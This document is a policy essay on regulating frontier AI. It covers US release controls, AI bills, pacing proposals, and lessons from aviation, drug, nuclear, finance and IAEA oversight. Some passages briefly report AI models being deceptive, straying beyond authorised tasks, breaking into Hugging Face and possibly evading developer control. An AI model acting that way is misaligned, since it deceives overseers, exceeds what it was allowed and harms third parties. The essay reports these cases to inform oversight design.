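The best-known recent case concerns software used to select people as targets in Gaza. For *'Lavender'* (2024), Yuval Abraham of the Israeli magazine *+972* interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers, who said that the software had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants and that the army knew it was wrong in about 10% of cases. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

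The Israeli military disputed this account. It said that it didn't use AI to identify militants, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to verify independently that each target was lawful.

If the officers' account is right, commanders made the important decisions earlier, when they accepted the error rate and allowed such brief checks. The approval did not control who was targeted, because checking that a target is male can't reveal that he is the wrong man. If the military's account is right, the analysts provided a much stronger safeguard. Records of how long the analysts took and how often they rejected a target would help settle the dispute.

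A few seconds to veto an attack may be enough in other circumstances. For example, a ship's crew might switch on a missile-defence system for an hour in an area with no civilian aircraft. The crew exercises most of its control by choosing that time and place, and the chance to veto adds a little more. No similar decision made in advance can establish that a particular person on a list is a combatant.

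Governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to draft the rules, but governments haven't decided whether they will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

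U.S. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act in June 2026. The Miami Herald's *Sen. Schiff introduces bill to restrict Defense Department's use of AI* describes it as an attempt to limit the use of AI in lethal strikes, with rules for both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Covering semi-autonomous weapons matters because a system that only recommends targets can still largely determine which ones are struck.

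### How the US government influences releases

No American statute requires a company to get federal approval before it releases a model. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, set up a voluntary scheme. Companies can submit models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch.

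But the government has other powers. Within days of Anthropic releasing Claude Fable 5 that month, the Commerce Department placed export controls on the company's latest models. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to concerns about vulnerabilities. Export controls are meant to keep technology out of foreign hands, but a company with customers around the world has a strong reason to avoid them, which makes it harder to refuse a "voluntary" request.

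Two people told CNBC that by July the Trump administration was deciding which organisations could use the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). The administration had also asked OpenAI to restrict access to GPT-5.6. A White House official denied that the government approves private companies' releases.

The administration finalised a testing framework in August. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that companies were asked to share previews of powerful models before release. The framework was still secret in September. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system and notes that outsiders don't know which models it covers, who has seen the rules, or whether companies may still share models with foreign governments.

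A secret and informal system can move quickly, which is useful when a model turns out to be dangerous a week before launch. But a company can't easily challenge a refusal that isn't on record, and the public can't tell whether officials held a model back because of a safety test or a political quarrel.

The EU has clearer powers, but they mostly apply after release. Its AI Office can demand remedial measures from developers of general-purpose models, and since July 2026 it has been able to add penalties of up to 5% of their average daily turnover for each day a breach continues. At the full rate, these penalties would pass 3% of a year's turnover, the usual maximum fine for these developers, after about seven months.

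### When companies hold models back

Companies sometimes restrict their own models. In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because it was unusually good at hacking. Anthropic wanted them to find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had similar tools. In June, the company released Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

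OpenAI went further in September and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, found that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

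These decisions show that a company will sometimes give up revenue because of a bad test result. They are weaker evidence that companies will do so whenever they should, since outsiders rarely hear about models released despite bad results. A company can also change its standards, and its rivals don't have to follow them.

A model withheld from customers could still do damage during its developer's internal tests, as other models did in 2026.

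### Three bills in Congress

Three bills would give federal power over AI releases a firmer legal basis. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Senator Schiff | Representative Trahan |
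| Who tests | Government evaluators placed inside companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Control over release | Models must meet federal standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block a release | A developer needs approval before release | The government can block a dangerous model, but there are no binding federal safety standards |
| Status in early December 2026 | Discussion draft | Introduced on 3 December | Revised version of a July bill |

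Baum and Laux's distinction between a gate and a switch applies to agencies as well as to individual overseers. The MONITOR Act would create a gate, because a model would stay unreleased until someone approved it. A power to block works more like a switch, because the agency has to act to stop a model. An understaffed agency would delay every model if it had to approve each one, but might miss the dangerous ones if it only had the power to block.

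The SAFE AI Act would also require models to be tested before companies use them internally, which could have mattered in 2026. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, so someone whose systems an agent broke into might be able to claim compensation without showing that the developer broke a safety rule. Jacobs said in the statement *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that the bill would include civil penalties and emergency powers to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger.

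The emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most other measures would not start for 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, those measures would begin in about July 2028. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem. A new agency would need time to hire testers and write standards, but the government could require companies to share their own test results much sooner.

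The July text of Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk partly as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage, through a cyberattack that a model carries out with "no meaningful human oversight or intervention". If a tired employee approved every command, a developer could argue that there was meaningful oversight and that this part of the definition didn't apply. Other parts might still cover the attack, for instance if the model evaded its developer's control.

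None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, but FRONTIER's forerunner in June would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation called that a "generational mistake" (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The issue isn't settled, because a separate Senate draft reported in September would also override state AI laws. That draft would let the government block releases and let companies appeal to a federal court (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

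Other proposals are narrower. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a model at least 21 days before release, but wouldn't require them to fix any problems the agency found. A House bill introduced in July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

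### The case for prior approval

The argument for requiring approval before release has four premises:

1. Some models could cause severe harm that nobody could undo after release.
2. Testing can identify enough of those models in advance.
3. A government agency would make better release decisions than the developer.
4. The harm prevented would outweigh the cost of delaying or blocking models.

The first premise is most convincing for open models, because a developer can't recall a model that people have downloaded. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, though perhaps not before someone has used it in a cyberattack. Liability gives developers a reason to be careful, but no company could fully compensate the victims of a large enough disaster.

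One objection to the second premise is that regulators lack expertise. The Institute for Security and Technology made a related point about an earlier federal framework, which would have let developers release a model if the government's testers missed a deadline. The requirement's effect would therefore have depended on the testing centre's capacity. The institute also partly answers the objection. It argues that a government team could test the leading developers' models because there are only about five such developers, and that it might do so faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* likewise proposes that the government do the testing first and hand it over gradually if a private market develops.

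More staff wouldn't fully solve the problem, because even expert testers can miss dangerous behaviour. Passing a test is therefore weaker evidence that a model is safe than failing is that it is dangerous. An agency could justify blocking a model that had helped testers plan a biological attack, but it would have weaker grounds for certifying another model as safe.

The third premise rests on a conflict of interest, because a developer earns the revenue from a release but bears only part of any harm it causes. Regulators can have bad incentives too, and critics worry about regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is meant to police. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that large companies had read the White House framework while open-source developers were mostly left out. A small developer can't prepare for a test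 if it doesn't know the rules.

One reply is to exempt small companies. Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) places a developer in the "large" tier only if it has revenues above $50 million and at least $1 billion in specified spending. This would protect start-ups from the strictest rules, but it wouldn't stop a regulator from growing too friendly with the largest firms. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would see far more than outsiders, but they would also work every day beside people who might later offer them jobs. Published standards, a ban on evaluators moving straight to a company they had tested, and appeals to a court would help.

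For the fourth premise, suppose that one model in 50 would cause a disaster if released, and that testers would catch half of those. Reviewing 100 models would then prevent one disaster. Leaving aside safe models that testers wrongly blocked, the reviews would be worthwhile if the disaster would have cost more than the 100 reviews, including the benefits lost to delay. For a $1 billion disaster, each review could cost up to $10 million, and a month's delay could easily cost a leading developer and its customers more than that. For a $1 trillion disaster, the limit would be $10 billion. These numbers are invented, but the example shows why people who disagree about the worst outcomes rarely agree about licensing.

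While a model is delayed, defenders can't use it to find software flaws and researchers can't use it for medical research. *RTFB on the New Proposed CAIP AI Bill*, a discussion of an earlier licensing proposal, includes the objection that an AI regulator could stop most innovation, as American nuclear regulators allegedly did. Staged access can recover some of the lost benefits. Mythos Preview's first users could repair their software while the general public waited, although somebody still had to decide which users to trust.

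An American approval requirement also wouldn't bind developers in other countries. According to Office of Rep. Lieu's *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill*, the Trump administration has argued that heavy restrictions could hurt American competitiveness. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, replies there that "brakes are the reason cars go fast". He may be right that customers will trust a controlled technology more, but that trust doesn't help much against a dangerous foreign model that never went through the American process. Restrictions on advanced chips may slow foreign rivals, and an international agreement could apply the same test to everyone, but either would have to work alongside the licensing law.

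Licensing AI models also faces a constitutional objection. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether a model's weights count as speech, but any licensing scheme should include free-speech protections anyway. American courts have traditionally demanded clear standards, quick decisions and prompt court review when officials license speech. An unpublished framework would fit badly with that tradition. A short deadline could also compromise safety by forcing an agency to decide before it has tested the model properly.

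The premises best support a power to block a small number of very capable models when there is specific evidence of danger. They give weaker support to requiring a safety certificate for every new model, because nobody yet knows how to test whether a model is safe.

### Limits on pace

Release approval comes late if a company has already been using a model for months to develop its next one. Proposals to limit the pace of AI development are meant to slow that process.

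In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. More than 1,300 people signed, including chief executives and chief scientists, according to the office of Rep. Whitesides. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a bill written in response, would only direct the federal testing centre to track how well AI systems can develop their successors.

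Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed firmer limits in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies and government power to block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". Anthropic would find such rules easier to meet than a new competitor would, but the rules would also restrict Anthropic's own research.

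Suppose a company develops a much stronger model every six months. If it had to wait 90 days before using each new model, that model would have half as much time to help build its successor. Progress would slow by much less than half, because people and older models would keep working. The delay would be useful mainly if the company and outside evaluators spent it looking for dangerous behaviour.

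A California bill introduced on 8 December, SB 27, would impose a similar wait. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain in *Analyzing SB 27* that for a set period after a model's weights last changed, a very large developer couldn't use it to automate research on frontier AI, but could still train it, test it, sell access to it or use it for safety and security. A second rule would cap the share of a company's computing power used for such research. Both would start in April 2027 and apply to companies that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and trained at least one model above a set size. Lifland and colleagues support the bill because they think it could slow AI development, and they have advised one of its sponsoring organisations.

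Enforcing the wait would require detailed access to a company's records, because the same model might be used legally to fix a security flaw and illegally to speed up a training program. A cap on computing power has the same difficulty if companies can relabel research as safety work.

The SAFE AI Act is more flexible. The federal testing centre could require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow or the resources used in development. It could also require them to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect let the centre ban fully automated AI research.

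The centre would have to decide what counts as meaningful human control. If agents proposed 500 experiments overnight and a researcher quickly approved the whole list, a person would technically be in the loop. A stricter rule might require researchers to choose the goals themselves, approve each large training run, and explain the results to an evaluator without the agents' help.

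## How well safety regulators have worked in aviation, medicine, nuclear power and finance

Most of the powers that the AI bills would create already exist in other industries, where regulators have used them for decades.

| Field | Who inspects | What they can see | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | National agencies such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), partly through manufacturers' own staff | Designs, test results, factories and incident reports | A new design, the delivery of one aircraft, or a whole fleet |
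| Medicine | Agencies such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Trial data, factories and reports of side effects | The sale of a drug |
| Nuclear power | National regulators, and in some countries other nuclear companies | Control rooms, equipment and maintenance records | The operation of a reactor |
| Finance | Regulators and exchanges | Trades and firms' records, often only afterwards | Trading in one share or a whole market |

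### Aviation's falling accident rate

Flying has become far safer. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimate in *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024) that a passenger's risk of being killed fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22. The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), reports that the fatal accident rate fell from one per 3.5 million flights in 2012–16 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–25.

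Incident reporting probably deserves some of the credit. In December 1974, a TWA crew approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. A United crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's. In 1976 the FAA and NASA started a confidential system for collecting such reports. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, runs the system and removes names before sharing what it learns. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty, although crimes and accidents aren't covered. The FAA gives up some chances to punish people in return for learning about mistakes it would otherwise never hear of.

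Countries also agree to investigate accidents and publish the results, but many don't. IATA found that only 63% of accident reports from 2019 to 2023 met the international requirements. In Africa the figure was 19%.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA delegates much of the work of certifying an aircraft to its manufacturer. At Boeing, some employees check on the FAA's behalf that designs comply with the rules. They know the aircraft well, and the FAA would need many more engineers to do all the checking itself, but Boeing pays their salaries.

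The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down. The software relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors that measure the angle of the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down when nothing was wrong. A pilot could counter this with a switch, but MCAS would push the nose down again after five seconds.

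Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it immediately. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that FAA guidance allowed this assumption. Boeing had tested it in a simulator, but only by moving the tail surface that MCAS controlled. The tests left out the other effects of a failed sensor, such as a shaking control column and warnings about speed and altitude, so the problem was much clearer to the pilots than it would have been in the air.

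Boeing also had evidence that the assumption was wrong. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds, but in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds and called the result "catastrophic". CBS News reports that six internal documents mentioned this finding. Boeing never told the FAA about it, and the rules didn't require Boeing to. Boeing got the FAA's permission to leave MCAS out of the flight manual, so most pilots didn't know it existed.

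On 28 October 2018, a sensor failed on a Lion Air 737 MAX in Indonesia. An extra pilot in the cockpit recognised what was happening and told the crew to cut power to the motor that the flight-control software, MCAS, was using, and they landed safely. The captain reported several warnings but didn't mention that the crew had cut power to the motor. The next day, another crew flying the same aircraft countered the software more than 20 times before losing control, and all 189 people on board died.

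The FAA then estimated that the fault, if left unfixed, could cause as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the model's lifetime (AIN, *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes*, 2019). The agency told pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing changed the software. It assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would react correctly within ten seconds.

On 10 March 2019, the same kind of failure occurred on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The crew did use the cutout switches, but the nose was already too low and they had to keep pulling hard to stay level. Flight data suggest that someone later turned the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The crash killed 157 people, bringing the total for both crashes to 346. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after China, the EU and Canada had done so. The worldwide grounding lasted 20 months, according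 to NBC San Diego.

The House committee's Democratic staff partly blamed regulatory capture, finding that FAA managers had sometimes sided with Boeing against the agency's own engineers. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the FAA's representatives who responded said they had felt undue pressure.

But a less friendly regulator might have missed the fault too, because it would have lacked the same information. Boeing employees had planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, partly to avoid closer scrutiny. The FAA officials who agreed to remove MCAS from the manual didn't know that Boeing had just made it more powerful. The Department of Transportation OIG (2021), the department's internal watchdog, concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

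The FAA has since done more of the work itself. When it approved the smaller MAX-7 in August 2026, after a review that took almost a decade, the FAA (2026) said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, crew alerts and safety assessments. But closer involvement doesn't guarantee an independent test. The Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced simulator tests of pilots' reaction times that the FAA conducted after the crashes.

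In July 2026, the FAA let Boeing resume final safety checks on all new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. For months, Boeing and the FAA had alternated weeks doing these checks, and their findings were similar (Funk (2026), in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). This was a sensible way to test delegation, although Boeing knew it was being tested. The checks are meant to show that each aircraft is fit to deliver, so they wouldn't reveal a flaw in a design the FAA had already approved, such as MCAS.

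### Drug approval and its costs

Before 1962, an American company could start selling a new drug if the FDA didn't object within 60 days. In Baum and Laux's terms, this power to object was a switch. In 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, received an application for thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. She repeatedly asked for better safety data, and each request restarted the 60-day period. By the end of 1961, doctors had linked the drug to severe birth defects. It harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide, but few in the United States.

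A less stubborn reviewer could have let the 60 days run out, and the drug could then have been sold without the FDA's approval. In 1962, Congress required companies to get that approval before sale and to show that a drug was effective as well as safe.

Drug trials before approval still miss many dangers. The Hospitalist notes that most of the main trials enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. If a drug seriously harms one user in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 1,000 people has about a 10% chance of including a single case. Once a million people take the drug, about 100 will be seriously harmed.

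The FDA was slow to act on evidence that the painkiller Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks. Merck began selling the drug in 1999. A trial published in 2000 found more heart attacks among its users than among people taking an older painkiller, but Merck argued that the older drug was protecting the heart. The FDA couldn't simply order a new warning, and it negotiated with Merck over the label until 2002. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004, after another of its own trials confirmed the risk. David Graham, an FDA safety scientist, and his colleagues estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. In 2007, Congress gave the FDA power to require label changes and further studies.

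Downing, Shah and colleagues followed 222 new drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. As *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval* summarises, 32% later had a safety problem serious enough for a prominent new warning, a public safety notice or withdrawal. For half of these drugs, the first such action came more than four years after approval. Only three were withdrawn for safety reasons. In Canada, companies or regulators withdrew 22 of 528 new drugs approved between 1990 and 2009, 19 of them for safety reasons, according to *How safe are new drugs?*

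A new warning on a drug can mean that approving it was a mistake or that later monitoring worked. In *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* (2026), Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues looked at 52 cancer drugs that the FDA had approved early on limited evidence. Of these, 69% later had a safety action, usually a new warning. The share was 92% for drugs whose required follow-up studies included safety analyses and 62% for those whose studies didn't. Regulators who look harder find more problems, so a drug with no new warnings isn't necessarily safer.

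Delay can also kill patients who would have benefited from a drug. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 law had more than halved the number of new drugs and left patients worse off overall. Critics replied that the decline began before the law and also happened in other countries. Officials may still be too cautious, because the victims of a delay, unlike those of a bad drug, usually can't be identified.

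A 1992 reform gives better evidence. Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, in return for targets on how quickly it decided on new drugs. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster access to drugs had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that at most about 56,000 years had been lost to drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons.

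*Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* cites studies that link faster drug approvals to more safety problems later. In Downing and colleagues' study, drugs approved just before a deadline had almost twice the rate of later problems compared with other drugs, but those reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate. Quick decisions may often be the easy ones, whereas reviewers who decide just before a deadline may have wanted more time.

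### Three Mile Island and inspection by peers

At Three Mile Island in 1979, a control panel light helped mislead the operators who shut off the emergency pumps. When the light went out, they assumed the relief valve had closed, but the light showed only whether the valve was receiving a signal to open. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes. About half the reactor's core melted, although little radiation escaped.

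Operators had made the same mistake 18 months earlier at Davis-Besse, a similar plant in Ohio, without serious damage. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors then urged it to send plants clearer instructions, but it hadn't by the time of the accident. As with the two airlines in 1974, a warning about a known danger didn't reach the people who needed it.

American nuclear companies responded to the 1979 Three Mile Island accident by creating their own inspectorate, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Its teams include staff from other plants, who can recognize a badly run control room. They grade each plant, and chief executives see how their rivals' plants compare. Joseph Rees explains in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that competitors accepted this because another serious accident at any plant could have ruined them all.

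Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to about one in the mid-1990s, but new training and better equipment came in over the same period. The institute also couldn't close a plant. It had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut it down in 1987, after learning that operators were sleeping on duty. The institute keeps its grades confidential, which may make staff more candid but leaves local residents uninformed.

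### Fukushima and the price of strict rules

In March 2011, a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and cut off the power needed to cool its reactors. Three of them melted down. In 2008 the plant's owner, TEPCO, calculated that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible, but it didn't build higher defences, and it didn't give the regulator the estimate until four days before the disaster.

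An independent commission set up by Japan's parliament concluded in 2012 that the Fukushima nuclear accident resulted from "collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO", the plant's operator. The nuclear regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Like the FAA, the regulator had legal powers to demand safer equipment, but it had let the industry resist or delay new requirements. Japan replaced it with a more independent agency the same year.

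Regulators can also do harm by making nuclear power too expensive. Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated in *Electricity generation and health* (2007) that coal power in Europe caused about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, mostly through air pollution, compared with fewer than 0.1 for nuclear power. A large reactor produces about eight terawatt-hours a year. If strict rules lead a company to generate that electricity from coal instead, the extra pollution could kill about 200 people a year.

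After the Fukushima accident, Japan shut down its other reactors and burned more fossil fuels, and electricity prices rose. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated that people cut back on heating as a result, and that this caused more deaths in cold weather than the accident did.

It is harder to say how much safety rules contributed to the high cost of American reactors. Construction costs rose steeply from the 1970s, and new requirements forced some builders to redo finished work. But Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found in 2020 that falling productivity on construction sites was also an important cause. Cheap gas and slower growth in electricity demand discouraged new plants too. Defenders of strict rules can also argue that the rules may have kept some reactors open by preventing another serious accident, which might have closed the whole industry.

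### Knight Capital and automatic halts

On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. A technician had failed to copy new software to one of eight servers, so an instruction meant for the new software activated an old program on that server. The old program sent millions of orders to the market while processing 212 customer orders.

According to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before trading opened. Nobody acted on them, partly because the firm hadn't designed them as alerts. When staff tried to fix the problem, they removed the new software from the other seven servers, which made it worse. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop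 trading, so a person had to notice that it had been exceeded.

An SEC rule already required firms like Knight to have automatic controls on their orders. The SEC fined Knight $12 million for breaking the rule, but only in 2013, after the accident. A regulator could have found the gap earlier by testing the controls, for instance by asking Knight to show what happened when an account passed its limit.

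Exchanges have automatic limits of their own. If the S&P 500 share index falls 7% in a day, American exchanges normally stop trading for 15 minutes. They stop again at 13%, and at 20% they close for the day. These halts give people time to think in a market that can crash faster than anyone can work out what is happening. During the "flash crash" of May 2010, an exchange's computers paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds. Prices then stabilised and began to recover.

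Badly designed halts can make a panic worse. On 4 January 2016, China introduced a market-wide halt that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market after a 7% fall. It closed the market on two of its first four days, apparently because traders rushed to sell before they were locked out, and China then suspended it. Market-wide halts also do little to prevent ruinous losses at a single firm like Knight, because these can occur while the market as a whole barely moves.

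### Why a regulator's effect is hard to measure

Regulators' effect on airline safety is hard to measure because nobody can observe the same airlines without a regulator. Some of the fall in accidents since the 1970s would have happened anyway, because engines, weather forecasts and navigation improved. Regulators also deserve some credit for the technology, since they have required airlines to install equipment such as collision warnings.

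IATA reports 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025 among airlines that had passed its safety audit, and 2.55 among the rest. The audit may make airlines safer, but this comparison can't isolate its effect, because well-run airlines are more likely to seek and pass an audit and may also fly newer aircraft to better airports.

Serious accidents are so rare that one year's count is a poor measure of safety. The rise in fatal airline accidents from seven in 2024 to eight in 2025 is therefore no evidence that safety declined. The trend is clearer over longer periods. Airlines made about 172 million flights in 2021–25. At the 2012–16 rate, about 49 would have ended in a fatal accident, but only about 31 did. The difference is probably too large to be luck, but it doesn't show who was responsible for the improvement. Nuclear disasters are too rare for even this comparison.

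The best evidence comes from regulators that choose at random whom to inspect. In a 2012 paper, David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared California workplaces in dangerous industries that the state had randomly selected for safety inspections with similar workplaces it hadn't selected. They reported that injuries were 9.4% lower at the inspected workplaces, with no detectable loss of jobs. Governments wouldn't license reactors at random, but many could randomise some of their inspections. An AI regulator could randomise audits of companies' incident records.

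### What the more successful regulators had in common

Warnings spread quickly where oversight worked well. Aviation's reporting system, for example, lets airlines learn from each other's near misses. Before the 737 MAX crashes, however, the most important warning stayed inside Boeing. The company had no duty to pass on its test results, so protecting people who report problems would not have been enough. Regulators need both candid reports from individuals and the power to make companies hand over data.

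Independence helps only if the regulator can also act on what it knows. Kelsey could keep thalidomide off the market, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could shut Peach Bottom. The FDA had good reason to worry about Vioxx but too little power over the drug's label. The FAA had an estimate of future crashes and the power to ground the MAX, but it waited. It mistakenly trusted pilots to make up for a faulty system, as Uber did with its safety driver.

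Automatic limits work best when a failure happens within seconds and somebody can define the danger in advance. A broker can cap the size of an account, but nobody can write a simple numerical limit for a drug's unknown side effects. Drug regulators have to rely on slower monitoring and accept that some patients will be harmed before anyone notices.

Researchers disagree about how far this experience applies to AI. In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt argues that complex algorithms resemble drugs because their effects are hard to predict or explain. He says an agency should be able to keep the most dangerous algorithms off the market until tests show they are safe. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that safety depends heavily on how and where people use a model. The same model can write an honest marketing email or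 a fraudulent one, so testing the model alone can't show whether it is safe.

Their objection is strongest for misuse of general-purpose models. A drug also has many possible uses, but the FDA approves it for particular conditions and doses. An agency could do the same for narrow AI such as the head-scan software, but listing the approved uses of a model that can do almost any office task would be much harder. The objection is weaker when a model takes harmful actions that nobody requested, since a regulator could test for some of those before release.

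AI also changes faster than aircraft. Airlines fly the same type of aircraft for decades, which gives investigators time to find its faults, while AI companies replace their leading models within months. Aviation regulators have trouble even with slower updates. The Boeing 737 MAX was the twelfth new version of an aircraft first certified in 1967, and the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA's guidance didn't adequately cover new technology in existing models. The inspector general's website still lists the recommendation to fix this as open.

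## How well international inspection has worked for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons

International weapons inspectors report what they find, and other governments decide what to do about it. The inspectors can't close a weapons plant, whereas the FAA can ground an aircraft and the FDA can stop the sale of a drug. Some AI executives and researchers want a similar international inspection body for AI, partly because one country's laws can't restrain developers in another.

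### How nuclear safeguards work

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets five countries keep nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. The other members promise not to build any and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check. According to the IAEA's overview, the checks, known as safeguards, work roughly like this:

1. The government declares its nuclear material and the design of its facilities.
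2. Inspectors compare each plant's records with the government's reports and measure the material themselves.
3. They put tamper-proof seals on containers and install cameras, so that they can tell whether anyone moved material between visits.
4. They return for routine inspections, some of them unannounced. They can demand a special inspection if the government's explanations are inadequate.
5. If the agency's 35-nation board finds a breach, it reports the country to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

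The accounting in the second step rests on a simple sum:

*missing material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock*

Suppose a plant starts the year with 400 kg of plutonium, receives 100 kg and ships out 150 kg. It should have 350 kg left. If inspectors measure only 342 kg, then 8 kg is missing, which is about what the IAEA assumes a country needs for its first bomb.

No measurement is exact, though. At a large plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, an error of 1% is 80 kg, enough for ten bombs. Seals and cameras can reveal that somebody opened a container even when measurements are too imprecise to show a loss.

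The IAEA inspects nuclear sites with only about 275 regular inspectors, according to one of its publications. In 2023 it verified 26,000 seals and maintained 1,376 cameras, by its own figures, and in 2024 it made more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites. It concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 countries. For another 92, it could vouch only for the material the government had declared, so a secret plant remained possible.

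### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq had more than one secret plant. Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors visited its Tuwaitha research centre twice a year but saw only the declared facilities, which occupied not much more than a quarter of the site, according to the IAEA Bulletin (1992). Iraq ran a huge weapons programme for more than ten years, entirely separate from the activities it declared, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2012).

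The inspectors' reports on Iraq were accurate but limited in scope. A British minister told Parliament that they had found no significant diversion of the material under safeguards (Hansard, 1991). But if Iraq hadn't invaded Kuwait, its long-term nuclear weapons programme would probably have produced a small arsenal by the mid-1990s, according to the Washington Institute's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapons Program* (1998).

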